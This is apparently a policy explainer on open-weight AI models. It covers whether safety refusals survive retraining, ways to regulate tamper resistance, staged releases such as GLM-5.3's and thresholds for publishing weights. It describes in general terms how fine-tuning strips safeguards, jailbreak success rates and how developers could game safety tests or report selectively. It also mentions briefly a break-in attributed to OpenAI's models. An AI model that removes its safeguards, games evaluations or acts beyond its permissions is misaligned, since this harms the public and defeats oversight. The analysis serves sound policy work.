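Data is likely to cost an attacker more than computing. O'Brien and colleagues used 24,453 documents from the WMDP project, whose datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. They estimate that collecting good data for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. Dangerous material might be harder to assemble than the harmless substitutes they used.

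Suppose the data costs $50,000. The 10,000-step attack then costs $50,136, and a defence that forces the attacker to train ten times longer adds only about $1,200. A defence that requires better data could add much more. Filtering the pretraining data has this advantage over training the model to refuse, because the attacker has to teach the model a subject rather than get it to use information it already contains.

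Only the first attacker has to retrain the model, however, if later users can download the result. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that capable AI models may also do some of the engineering for an attacker. A safeguard that takes an expert team a month to remove in one year could therefore take a less skilled person much less time in the next.

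### Could a law require tamper resistance today?

No developer could currently meet a law that required refusals to survive determined retraining. The UK AI Security Institute wrote in 2025 that no current solution offers a hard guarantee of safety, and later tests have not changed that. Thinking Machines likewise says developers cannot treat refusals as a durable safeguard.

A more realistic rule would require only that a developer starting a new model filter hazardous biology out of the training data and show that the model still lacks that knowledge after a stated amount of retraining. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that this is possible for small models, and a large developer could afford the filtering. A developer could not easily comply for a model it had already trained, because it would have to repeat the training from the start. It also could not promise that the model would be harmless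 with a search engine, because no known safeguard both stops a model from using hazardous information it is given and survives retraining.

Industry practice was far behind even this in November 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, compared eight companies. Seven of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, had released open-weight models, and the institute listed "no tamper-resistant safeguards" for the releases of all seven. This is slightly harsh on OpenAI, which had filtered gpt-oss's training data, though without a visible effect.

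The EU's code of practice calls for safeguards that are "sufficiently robust" but gives no figure. Legislators who want a more definite rule could set a fixed pass mark, require the best available method or require developers to report what they did.

#### A fixed pass mark

A pass mark might require a model's score on a hazardous biology test to stay within five points of guessing after $10,000 worth of retraining. Everyone would know the standard in advance, and an outside tester could check it. Qi and colleagues give the example of safes, where a TL-15 rating means that the safe has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Someone may still be able to open the safe, but a buyer knows what the rating means.

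Burglars usually have limited time to break into a safe, but someone who has downloaded a model can spend years trying to remove its safeguards. A rating based on 15 minutes of effort would therefore be little help in predicting whether a safeguard will last.

Developers could game a pass mark by training a model against the official attacks. TAR resisted many of the attacks in its original tests but failed when researchers repeated or slightly changed them. A developer could also run the test several times and submit the best result, or use a defence that delays the attacker just past the official limit. Even an honest pass could mislead because, as *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out, someone running a model at home can manipulate its prompts or internal activity without retraining it.

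Regulators could make the retraining test harder to game by keeping some attacks secret, repeating each one and counting the worst result. They should limit the attacker's money and data as well as the number of training steps. Zloczower and colleagues would also measure harmfulness throughout the attack, check whether the model remains useful, and attack an undefended version in the same way. Without that comparison, a model might pass because the attack was weak.

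#### The best available method

A duty to use the best available method would adapt as research improved. If the law set a pass mark instead, legislators would have to keep revising it. The duty would also avoid requiring something that nobody can do.

It is unclear which method best protects refusals. VAA preserved them on Zephyr but not on Qwen3-8B, and TAR helped slightly on one of the three models to which Hossain and colleagues applied it. Requiring either method could make a model much less useful while adding little protection. For hazardous scientific knowledge, thorough filtering of training data has the best evidence, and the UK AI Security Institute considers the choice of training data one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models.

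A developer could technically comply by using a weak version of a good method. OpenAI, for example, could truthfully have said that it filtered gpt-oss's data. A developer could also choose whichever defence did best in its inventors' own tests, or claim that filtering was not "available" because training had already finished. The duty would have to apply before training and specify what counts as thorough, for example by setting the share of known hazardous documents that a filter must catch. Even then, the best method might not protect a very capable model well enough.

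#### A duty to report

Any developer could now meet a duty to report what it filtered, how it tested the safeguards and how much retraining they withstood. The UK AI Security Institute has already written an example checklist for open-weight releases. Such reports would fill a gap. Casper and colleagues note that model cards often omit how much data the developer filtered, which makes it hard to work out why filtering succeeds in one model and fails in another.

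A developer could most easily game this duty through selective reporting, such as testing only a short attack, leaving out failed runs or publishing an average. TAR's average of 31.3 percent looked close to guessing even though two of the 28 attacks had broken the safeguard. Tamirisa and colleagues disclosed those failures, but a company with a product to release might not. A standard form should therefore require the worst result, the number of attempts, the cost of each attack and any loss of ordinary ability.

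A reporting duty is the most practical of the three as a general requirement today, and legislators could add a filtering requirement for new models in fields such as virology, where the evidence is best. A fixed pass mark would make more sense once reports on larger models show what developers can achieve. Until then, a developer subject only to a reporting duty could accurately report that its model's refusals last for ten minutes of retraining and still publish the weights.

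## What does a staged or delayed release achieve?

Determined retraining removes the safeguards in published weights, so much depends on what happens before the weights come out. Staged and delayed releases both hold the weights back for a while. A staged release lets some people use the model while the developer still controls it, so the developer can gather evidence from real use and fix the problems it finds. A delayed release gives people outside the company time to prepare, for instance by fixing software that the model could help criminals break into.

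A staged or delayed release can show a developer how people use a model and give others time to prepare, but it doesn't always do both. A company that withholds a finished model for six months learns nothing about how people would use it. If it instead opens the model to monitored users for two weeks and then publishes the weights, it may learn a good deal but give others little time to prepare.

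### GPT-2 and the range of release options

OpenAI both delayed and staged the release of GPT-2, a text generator it announced in February 2019. The company feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so at first it published only a small version with 124 million parameters. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full one, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Between releases, OpenAI looked for misuse of the smaller versions and worked with outside researchers, including a team at Cornell University that asked people how credible they found the model's news stories. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse.

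At each step OpenAI published weights that it could not take back, so it controlled only the versions it had not yet released. Even that control was weaker than it looked, because two recent graduates of Brown University published their own replica of the full model in August 2019, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's 2019 report on the GPT-2 release, later described a wider range of six release levels in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023): fully closed, gradual release, hosted access through a website, access through an API, downloadable weights, and full openness, which includes the training data and code. At the hosted and API levels, many people can use a model while the developer keeps ongoing control. Recent proposals for staged release mostly involve moving a model through these levels instead of publishing larger and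 larger versions.

### What each stage can reveal

Thinking Machines proposes several stages between a closed model and published weights. The first users are defenders, such as companies that maintain widely used software, who use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. The developer learns what the model can do against real software, which is better evidence than a score on a practice challenge. But defenders can only send the model requests and cannot change it, so the developer learns little about what retraining would add.

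Vetted defenders can then fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. Thinking Machines sells hosted fine-tuning through a service called Tinker. Customers choose the data and the training method but never receive the weights, and the developer can monitor them and revoke their access. This stage can show the developer what people with specialist data get out of a model, which its own testers can only guess at. The team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US military research agency DARPA, had fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. Thinking Machines accepts that hosted fine-tuning allows worse misuse than an ordinary API does, but considers the risk lower than with published weights.

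Vetted safety researchers get white-box access, which lets them examine and alter the model's internal workings. They can then learn whether a safeguard fails and why. For example, researchers with open weights discovered that refusals depend largely on the first few words of an answer. If the vetted researchers receive their own copy of the weights, a leak would have the same effect as publication, so a cautious developer would have them work on its own machines.

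In the last stage before publishing the weights, the developer gives the general public monitored access to the model. The logs show what kinds of misuse people attempt, and can also reveal ordinary faults, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy.

A developer could add a further stage, called a split deployment, in which it publishes some of the model's layers and runs the rest on its own servers. Nobody could get an answer without those servers, so the developer could still cut off abusers or withdraw the model, and outsiders could study the published layers. But a clinic could not use the model offline, and a skilled attacker might train a replacement for the missing layers.

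Thinking Machines says that these stages need not end in publication and that each step should depend on the evidence. It has not yet settled what evidence would justify the next step, what should pause progress, or how to measure whether society's defences are ready. It plans to publish a more detailed framework that includes conditions for stopping. Until a developer has such conditions, outsiders can't tell whether it moved to the next stage because the evidence supported doing so.

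### Two weeks with GLM-5.3

Z.AI, the Chinese developer that worked on the open-weight framework with Concordia AI, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, says the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during the later part of training. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company planned to release the weights in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening its safeguards. They quoted Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying weights.

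Selected security partners evaluated GLM-5.3 first, in controlled settings. According to Tse and colleagues, broader access and an API followed, and the weights came last. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, written before the weights were released, lists subscriptions from $18 a month. noze's *GLM-5.3* dates the release of the weights to 25 August, three days ahead of Z.AI's deadline, while Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives 28 August and says that the deadline had passed. The whole release therefore took between 11 and 14 days.

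The most impressive result came before the two weeks of staging. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, tested the model with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with security companies including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. They found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) attributes more than 2,400 flaws to Z.AI's GLM models in general, and notes that the company disclosed them on the day of the announcement. The work was useful to defenders but is little evidence of what staging added.

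Z.AI has disclosed much less about what it learned during the staged release. The model card gives scores for hacking ability. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent, up from 24.4 percent for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The card has no results from the safety evaluation and does not describe any resulting fixes.

Outsiders soon found weaknesses in the published model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, and report that the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. In October the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had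 seen from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Both kinds of test can be run before publication, so a longer evaluation with more outsiders could have produced both findings while Z.AI could still choose whether to release the model.

Z.AI had also said that it would reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, but this restriction could not outlast the release. The company acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models for as long as the companies offer them. It also reports that Z.AI had by then released the weights of a smaller version,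 GLM-5.3 Flash. If that version has much of the same hacking ability, attackers did not have to wait the full two weeks.

### The delay of gpt-oss

OpenAI's 2025 release of gpt-oss was closer to a pure delay. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel) reports that the company postponed the release in July for more safety testing. It published the weights in August.

The delay gave OpenAI time to test the model but did little to help others prepare, because defenders had no general access to it in the meantime. The delay's value therefore depended on whether a bad test result would have stopped the release. Petropoulos and colleagues note that two other developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable evaluations.

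### How far open models trail in cybersecurity

Defenders can prepare for a dangerous open-weight model before it exists if they have access to a closed model with the same abilities. Their time to prepare is roughly the lag between the best closed models and the best open ones.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated this lag in the summer of 2026 by finding which older closed models the new open ones matched. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. In a longer exercise, a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025.

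The institute considers the longer exercises weaker evidence because it has few of them. The simulated networks also had no active defenders. The testers did not try to get the most out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The open models were also cheaper to run. One long attempt cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker using a cheaper model can make more attempts for the same money, which partly compensates for the model being weaker.

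Epoch AI, a research group, reached a similar figure using a different method. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) placed GLM-5.3's hacking ability level with that of the best closed models 6 to 7 months earlier. Epoch AI puts the lag in general ability at about four months since January 2026, so open models seem to be further behind in hacking than in most other work.

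Defenders have made some use of this interval. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model for hacking, to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Fasano and colleagues, these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similar model, and GLM-5.3 ended that head start after four to five months. Epoch AI's estimate of a 6 to 7 month lag implies a longer head start. It would put GLM-5.3 level with models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed, so GLM-5.3 would not yet have caught up with it.

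Attackers with little money may have to wait longer still. Cornelißen reports that GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the leading models within a year.

### A three-month wait and a rival after two

An open-weight developer that delays its own release cannot count on getting the full delay, because another company may publish an equally capable model first. In a hypothetical example, a developer finishes a model that can find 1,000 serious flaws in common software. It gives defenders access at once and plans to publish the weights three months later. Defenders use the model to repair 300 flaws a month. After two months, another company publishes an equally capable model without warning, while 400 of the flaws are still unrepaired.

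| Case | Attackers first get such a model | Flaws repaired by then | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes at once | Immediately | 0 | 1,000 |
| It waits three months and no rival appears | After three months | 900 | 100 |
| It waits three months but a rival publishes after two | After two months | 600 | 400 |

The wait still helps, because defenders have repaired 600 flaws that attackers could otherwise have used. But the number of flaws left is four times what the developer planned for. In general, the useful part of a delay ends when the developer releases its model or someone else publishes an equal one, whichever comes first.

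A long delay is less likely to succeed when there are more competitors, because any of them could publish an equal model before it ends. If five rivals each have a one-in-ten chance of doing so in any month, independently of one another, the chance that none does for three months is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21 percent.

Recently, no open-weight model has stayed the most capable at hacking for long. CAISI, the US government centre that tests AI models, considered GLM-5.2 the most capable in June 2026. It then found that Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights were due at the end of July, did better. GLM-5.3 overtook Kimi K3 in August. A three-month delay in releasing GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 would have lasted longer than that model's lead.

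Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that advances in open-weight models make it pointless to debate one company's restraint. The worked example supports this only for the third month, because during the first two the first developer's restraint keeps its model from attackers. Once the rival has published, the first developer's release adds little risk, although its model may still have strengths that the rival's lacks. The developer could then publish early, or keep the model in a monitored stage to gather evidence and lose customers to the rival.

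Developers can also use a competitor's expected release as a reason to hurry. If two developers each expect the other to publish within weeks, each can say that waiting alone would achieve almost nothing, even though a joint wait of three months would give defenders the full three months.

### Trading antitrust protection for scheduled releases

Competitors that agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrict competition. Fear of breaking the law may also limit their cooperation on safety. According to an article in Lawfare, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 but used only models they had already released, possibly because sharing unreleased ones might attract regulators' attention.

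American labs have asked Congress for a safe harbour that would protect them from antitrust liability when they cooperate against security threats. These threats include theft of their models and distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a stronger one). *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, would require any lab that claimed this protection to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each version had passed an independent risk evaluation.

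The proposal's main aim is to compete with China. According to the proposal, Chinese open-weight models are popular partly because American releases are irregular, so developers can't plan around them. But a schedule would also help software companies and hospitals use a delay to prepare, because they would know roughly when a model was coming. The independent evaluation would take the decision to release away from the company that profits from it.

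A schedule and an evaluation can conflict, however. An evaluator who finds a serious problem a week before the due date must be able to postpone the release. If the lab then lost its antitrust protection, it would have a strong reason to dispute the finding or look for a more lenient evaluator. The law would therefore have to accept a failed evaluation as a valid reason for missing the date. It would also have to state whether the protection covered an agreement to delay, since cooperating to prevent theft differs from jointly holding back products. Even then, the bargain would bind only labs that wanted the protection, and any other developer could publish an equally capable model first.

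### Monitored users and later attackers

Critics of staging can object that the people a developer watches differ from those it should worry about. It chooses its first users because they are trustworthy. Once the public has access, serious criminals still have good reason to avoid a service that logs their requests, especially if they know the weights will be available in two weeks.

Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of attacker: ordinary users who rely on published jailbreaks, skilled developers who can fine-tune a model, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. A monitored service mostly attracts the first kind, but all four have access once the weights are published.

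Even if a staged release revealed no serious misuse, that would therefore prove little. Suppose a developer monitors 100,000 users, would notice every serious case of misuse, and finds none. The true rate is then below about 3 in 100,000, with 95 percent confidence. GLM-5.3 recently had about 410,000 downloads in a month on Hugging Face. If each download were a separate user, there could still be up to about 12 serious cases a month. The calculation also assumes that later users resemble the monitored ones, which is the point in dispute.

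Supporters can reply that a developer can ask trusted security teams to act as attackers, without waiting for real criminals to reveal themselves. With hosted fine-tuning, those teams can also retrain the model. Their work would add to the developer's own adversarial fine-tuning tests. The early stages are therefore mainly useful for discovering what the model can do, and they provide much weaker evidence about how many people will misuse it later.

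### Whether defenders use the time

A delay also achieves nothing if defenders do not act during it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* argues that attackers can change their tactics in a week while a hospital cannot. Security researchers commonly give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, more than six times as long as Z.AI held back GLM-5.3.

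A flaw also stays dangerous after it is found, until users of the affected software install a repair. The 10,000 vulnerabilities from Project Glasswing and the 2,436 from Z.AI's tests are counts of flaws found, so they don't show how many were repaired. A repair can even help attackers before users install it, because it shows them where the flaw is, as Epoch AI found with GLM-5.3 and Firefox.

Some defenders do move quickly. The AI platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models in July 2026, after American models had declined to help. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Guillermo Rauch, the head of the web-hosting company Vercel, said its engineers had tested GLM-5.3 for finding bugs and that the model's low cost would help defenders. Hugging Face and Vercel are both technology companies with skilled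 staff. For a delay to protect hospitals as well, the developer would have to work through the companies that supply and update hospital software.

How long a release should be delayed also depends on the danger. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw in days, but developing a vaccine or a new system for checking DNA orders takes far longer. A delay of a few weeks may therefore help against hacking but do almost nothing against biological weapons.

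### Stages with a fixed end date

Commercial pressure can make a staged release a formality. Before its selected partners had finished evaluating the model, Z.AI announced that full access would come in two weeks. Setting a date in advance makes it hard to delay the release over a bad result, particularly when customers are waiting and competitors release new models every few weeks. Z.AI released the weights within days of the target and has not published a result that would have stopped the release.

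Z.AI did at least postpone a release that it could have made immediately, and it told the public why. A developer can also earn some income during a staged release, as Z.AI could by selling subscriptions while it withheld the weights. That income gives a company some reason to be patient, but it can also give it a reason to prolong a profitable hosted stage and call the decision a safety measure.

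Outsiders could tell a real stage from a formality if, before the stage began, the developer published its conditions for moving to the next step. For a model like GLM-5.3, one condition might be that outside testers fail to get past its safeguards with simple techniques. The developer would then report the result and withhold the weights until the model passed. Retraining would still defeat safeguards that withstand simple techniques, so another condition would have to limit what the model can do with its safeguards removed.

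## Should danger thresholds be lower when release cannot be undone?

A developer or regulator could set the same capability threshold for every model, or a lower one for models whose weights the developer plans to publish. In the second case, a model might be safe enough to host but too dangerous to offer for download.

The argument for a lower threshold is that a model with a given level of ability can be expected to cause more harm if its weights are published than if its developer hosts it. Published weights reach every kind of user, anyone skilled enough can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the model if it proves more dangerous than expected.

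A model's expected harm rises with its score on a test of dangerous ability, and at any given score it is higher if the weights are published than if the model is hosted. If society accepts the same amount of expected harm in either case, a model with published weights reaches that amount at a lower score, so its danger threshold should be lower. This argument is weaker when the two expected harms are nearly equal, for example because the host barely monitors its customers.

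### Four factors and three zones

Tse and colleagues observe in the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework that nobody had yet set out risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. They take "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings from the general framework, then adjust the safety margin using four factors:

- Deployment environment is the setting in which people use the model, including its laws, users and oversight. Anyone can put an open-weight model to work in a hospital, a bank or an unregulated private project, so the developer has to allow for settings with no oversight at all.
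- Threat source is whoever or whatever could set off the harm, such as a criminal, a careless user or a flaw in the model. Publication admits every kind of attacker at once.
- Enabling capability is what the model can do that makes a particular harm possible. The most important are bottleneck capabilities, which largely determine whether an attack can succeed. For an open-weight model, the relevant ability is what a well-resourced attacker could extract by fine-tuning.
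- Societal resilience is a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, through measures such as better software security and checks on DNA orders.

A release crosses the threshold when the first three factors together exceed what society can absorb. The same model could therefore be too dangerous this year and acceptable later, once defences have improved. It could also be acceptable in one country but not in another. Because people everywhere can download the model, a developer that considered only a rich country's defences would underestimate the harm elsewhere.

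Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement rather than a separate test for each factor, and they give no figure for how much lower the threshold should be. Two developers could therefore follow the framework faithfully and reach opposite decisions about similar models.

The judgement places a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer may publish the weights, provided the risk is broadly acceptable even from versions that others have retrained for harm. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with extra measures. A host could add identity checks and monitoring, but an open-weight developer has to restrict the release, for example by giving access only to vetted researchers or running a hosted service while it evaluates the weights. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release until it has evaluated the model again.

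The rules for the yellow zone allow a staged release, but if the last stage is publishing the weights, it removes the restrictions that made the risk tolerable. Tse and colleagues call for new tests when the form of release changes, but they don't require a yellow model to reach the green zone before its weights are published. A regulator that adopted the zones would need to add that requirement.

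### Meta's single set of thresholds

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, uses the same three risk levels for hosted and open-weight models. A model is "high" risk if deploying it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe such as a biological attack. It is "critical" if continued development alone could do so, or if the model would uniquely enable such a catastrophe and Meta could not reduce the risk in the planned form of release. All other models are "moderate or lower".

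Meta's test depends on how a model will be released. If Meta might publish the weights or let customers fine-tune the model, its testers train the model further in the dangerous field. They also assume that attackers can retrain it to get past its safeguards. A model's hacking risk stays at moderate or lower if it solves less than 75 percent of simple challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each challenge. Suppose a model solves 70 percent before retraining and 80 percent after. It would pass as an ordinary hosted service, but as an open-weight model it would provisionally count as high risk until Meta had run harder tests. A single risk threshold can therefore work like a lower capability threshold for published weights.

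The 2025 version of the framework barred Meta from releasing a high-risk model. The 2026 version allows deployment if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate. This change matters less for open weights, because no known safeguard reliably survives determined retraining. If Meta applied its own assumptions about attackers strictly, it would still have to withhold the weights of a high-risk model. But its example of an acceptable standard in biology only requires a model to refuse or safely answer at least 80 percent of dangerous requests, and 40 percent under a typical set of attacks. A model could meet both figures and still lose its refusals within minutes of publication. Meta says it may demand more where the form of release increases the risk, but doesn't say how much more.

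The revision also made the framework stricter in one respect. A model previously had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophe to count as high risk, but now a substantial contribution is enough.

Meta published the weights of an 816-billion-parameter model in October 2026. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) states that the model met the release thresholds of the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", apparently a newer name for the policy. The model card included some results, but people could download the weights before the full evaluation report was available. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta is keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary. Meta's Alexandr Wang cited both security and performance, so it is hard to tell whether a danger threshold influenced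 that decision.

### Tiers and margins

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes replacing the choice between open and closed models with several levels of access. Most models would stay openly available. If a model exceeds a danger threshold but would clearly benefit science, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as the UK Biobank controls access to health data. Others could experiment in a sandbox, where they could use the model without holding its weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open level of access.

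With verified downloads, one careless recipient can let the weights leak. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, cite Meta's first LLaMA model, released in 2023, as evidence that restrictions on who may hold the weights are hard to enforce. A sandbox avoids this problem, but it gives researchers less freedom and someone has to pay to run it.

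Özcan and colleagues leave the thresholds to government AI safety institutes and outside experts. They want common standards because one company can publish what another would consider too dangerous. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its hosted model Opus 4 might help with weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek's openly available R1 scored higher on general benchmarks. The comparison is only suggestive, since general benchmarks don't measure help with weapons.

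Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) make a more specific proposal in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the University of California, Berkeley. They note that Anthropic defined its red line for weapons as human expertise, and they suggest a lower line for models intended for open release, such as halfway to expert level. When applying some thresholds, they would also ignore a model's refusals, because users can bypass or remove them.

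Raman and colleagues don't derive the halfway point from any estimate of harm, and they describe their general aim as "good, not perfect" thresholds. But they also warn against setting thresholds too low. A careful test may detect a small increase in ability, such as 10 percent better accuracy on one measure. If every detectable increase counted as intolerable, developers would have a reason to use less sensitive tests. They would instead treat a small increase as a reason to investigate further.

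### A model that passes as a service and fails as a download

Suppose a regulator scores models from 0 to 100 on how much they help with biological weapons, and sets the threshold at 50. A new model scores 42 as released and 47 after an adversarial fine-tuning test. The regulator adds a margin of 5 points for improvements that attackers might make later.

| Form of release and rule | Score that counts | Limit | Result |
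|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service, tested as released | 42 | 50 | Pass |
| Published weights, tested after retraining, no margin | 47 | 50 | Pass |
| Published weights, tested after retraining, with margin | 47 + 5 = 52 | 50 | Fail |
| Published weights, limit halfway to expert level | 47 | 25 | Fail |

The last row assumes that a score of 50 represents expert ability and 0 represents none. The second row is closest to Meta's approach, which accounts for the tools that exist at test time but specifies no allowance for later ones.

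The relevant score for the hosted model is 42 because its host prevents customers from retraining it for harm. If the host sold fine-tuning without checking how customers used it, the relevant score would be 47. That is still below the limit, and the host would need a smaller margin than an open-weight developer because it could respond when a new technique appeared.

For this model, the regulator could get the same result by testing it as released and lowering the limit from 50 to 40, with 5 points subtracted for retraining and 5 for later improvement. But another model might score 38 as released and 53 after retraining. It would pass the limit of 40 even though attackers could immediately retrain it past 50. Testing the retrained model is therefore safer than lowering the limit by the same amount for every open-weight model. The regulator should not do both, because comparing the adjusted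 score of 52 with the reduced limit of 40 would count the effects of retraining and later improvement twice.

The outcome in this example depends on the margin. If the regulator added 2 points instead of 5, the model would score 49 and pass. Measurement error could matter just as much. If the test is accurate only to within 4 points, the retrained model's true score could be 51 before the regulator adds any margin. Raman and colleagues recommend more testing when the range of uncertainty overlaps the threshold. A larger sample can narrow that range, but it can't show how much attackers will improve the model next year.

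### The case for marginal risk

These thresholds are absolute, meaning they depend on how dangerous a model is, regardless of which other models are available. The alternative is to judge a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of existing models. If anyone can already download an equally dangerous model, withholding another one hardly hinders attackers but deprives everyone else of the new model's benefits.

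Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing marginal risk:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

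They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six were incomplete. In two preliminary assessments of their own, they judged the marginal risk to be low for automated discovery of software flaws and substantial for fake sexual images. Attackers and defenders had long had other tools for finding software flaws, which was part of the reason for the low rating. They rated the risk from fake sexual images higher because people could fine-tune open image models to depict a specific person. The assessment of software flaws dates from early 2024, well before GLM-5.3 turned Firefox's security fixes into working attacks.

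The result of such an assessment depends heavily on the baseline. A new model may add a lot to what an attacker can do with a web search but almost nothing to what they can do with last month's best open-weight model. If the baseline is a hosted model with the same ability, the added risk falls somewhere in between, because the host may catch the attacker. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the host will do so, since hosts' safeguards also fail.

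Tse and colleagues base the scrutiny a release needs on how the model compares with the best closed models. An open-weight model that surpasses them requires the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that matches them gets a standard evaluation, and one well below them gets a simpler one. Since open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed models by several months, few would receive the strictest treatment. A model could also move into a lighter category because closed models had improved, even though it was as dangerous as before.

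Even a thorough assessment of marginal risk doesn't settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of release and can't account for kinds of harm nobody has thought of.

### How small increases add up

Each new release can become part of the baseline for judging the next. Raman and colleagues call it "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy" for developers to justify open-weight releases by comparison with earlier ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this danger to a frog in slowly heating water, and concludes that companies or regulators need a stable limit on tolerable risk before they can safely judge releases by their marginal risk.

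Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40 on the regulator's scale. One rule allows any new model that scores no more than 3 points above the best one available at the time. Another allows any new model that scores no more than 10 points above the original 40, however many releases there are.

| Release | Score | Increase over previous release | Increase over original baseline | Moving baseline, 3 points per release | Fixed baseline, 10 points in total |
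|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 3 | 3 | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | 46 | 3 | 6 | Pass | Pass |
| 3 | 49 | 3 | 9 | Pass | Pass |
| 4 | 52 | 3 | 12 | Pass | Fail |
| 10 | 70 | 3 | 30 | Pass | Fail |

Under the moving baseline, no single release looks alarming, but the tenth model scores 30 points higher than the original. Three different models led open-weight models in hacking between June and August 2026, and at one release a month, the whole sequence might take only ten months.

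Equal increases in the score also don't necessarily mean equal increases in harm. If the fourth model is the first that can help a novice past the hardest stage of making a weapon, its 3 points may matter more than all the others.

A limit on marginal risk differs from an absolute limit only if the baseline can change. With a fixed baseline of 40, for example, a cap of 10 points above it is the same as an absolute threshold of 50. A rule therefore has to specify what may change the baseline. Meta's framework is inconsistent on this. It covers only catastrophes that people couldn't cause with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI", a baseline that doesn't change as AI improves. But it also describes experiments that compare people who have the new model with people who have existing resources, including existing AI models. The second group becomes more capable with every release,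 so a very dangerous model could appear to add little risk.

A fixed cap can block releases that would add little risk. If a developer outside the regulator's reach publishes a model that scores 60, the cap still prevents a compliant developer from publishing one that scores 55, even though attackers can already get something better. The regulator could allow developers to match a model already in circulation but not exceed it, so that compliant developers don't raise the baseline themselves. The compliant developer would have to show that the two models are comparable after retraining, and at a similar cost, because a model that scores 55 and runs on a laptop may add considerable risk if the one that scores 60 needs a data centre.

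Better defences are a sounder reason to raise a cap than the publication of a more dangerous model. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* notes that defences can keep marginal risk low even as models improve. If laboratories that make DNA began checking every order, a regulator might tolerate a somewhat higher score in biology because the same ability would have become less harmful.

### What a lower threshold could cost

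A lower threshold can also weaken society's defences, because defenders use open-weight models too. A low limit on hacking ability could keep a useful model from people who would use it to fix security flaws in software.

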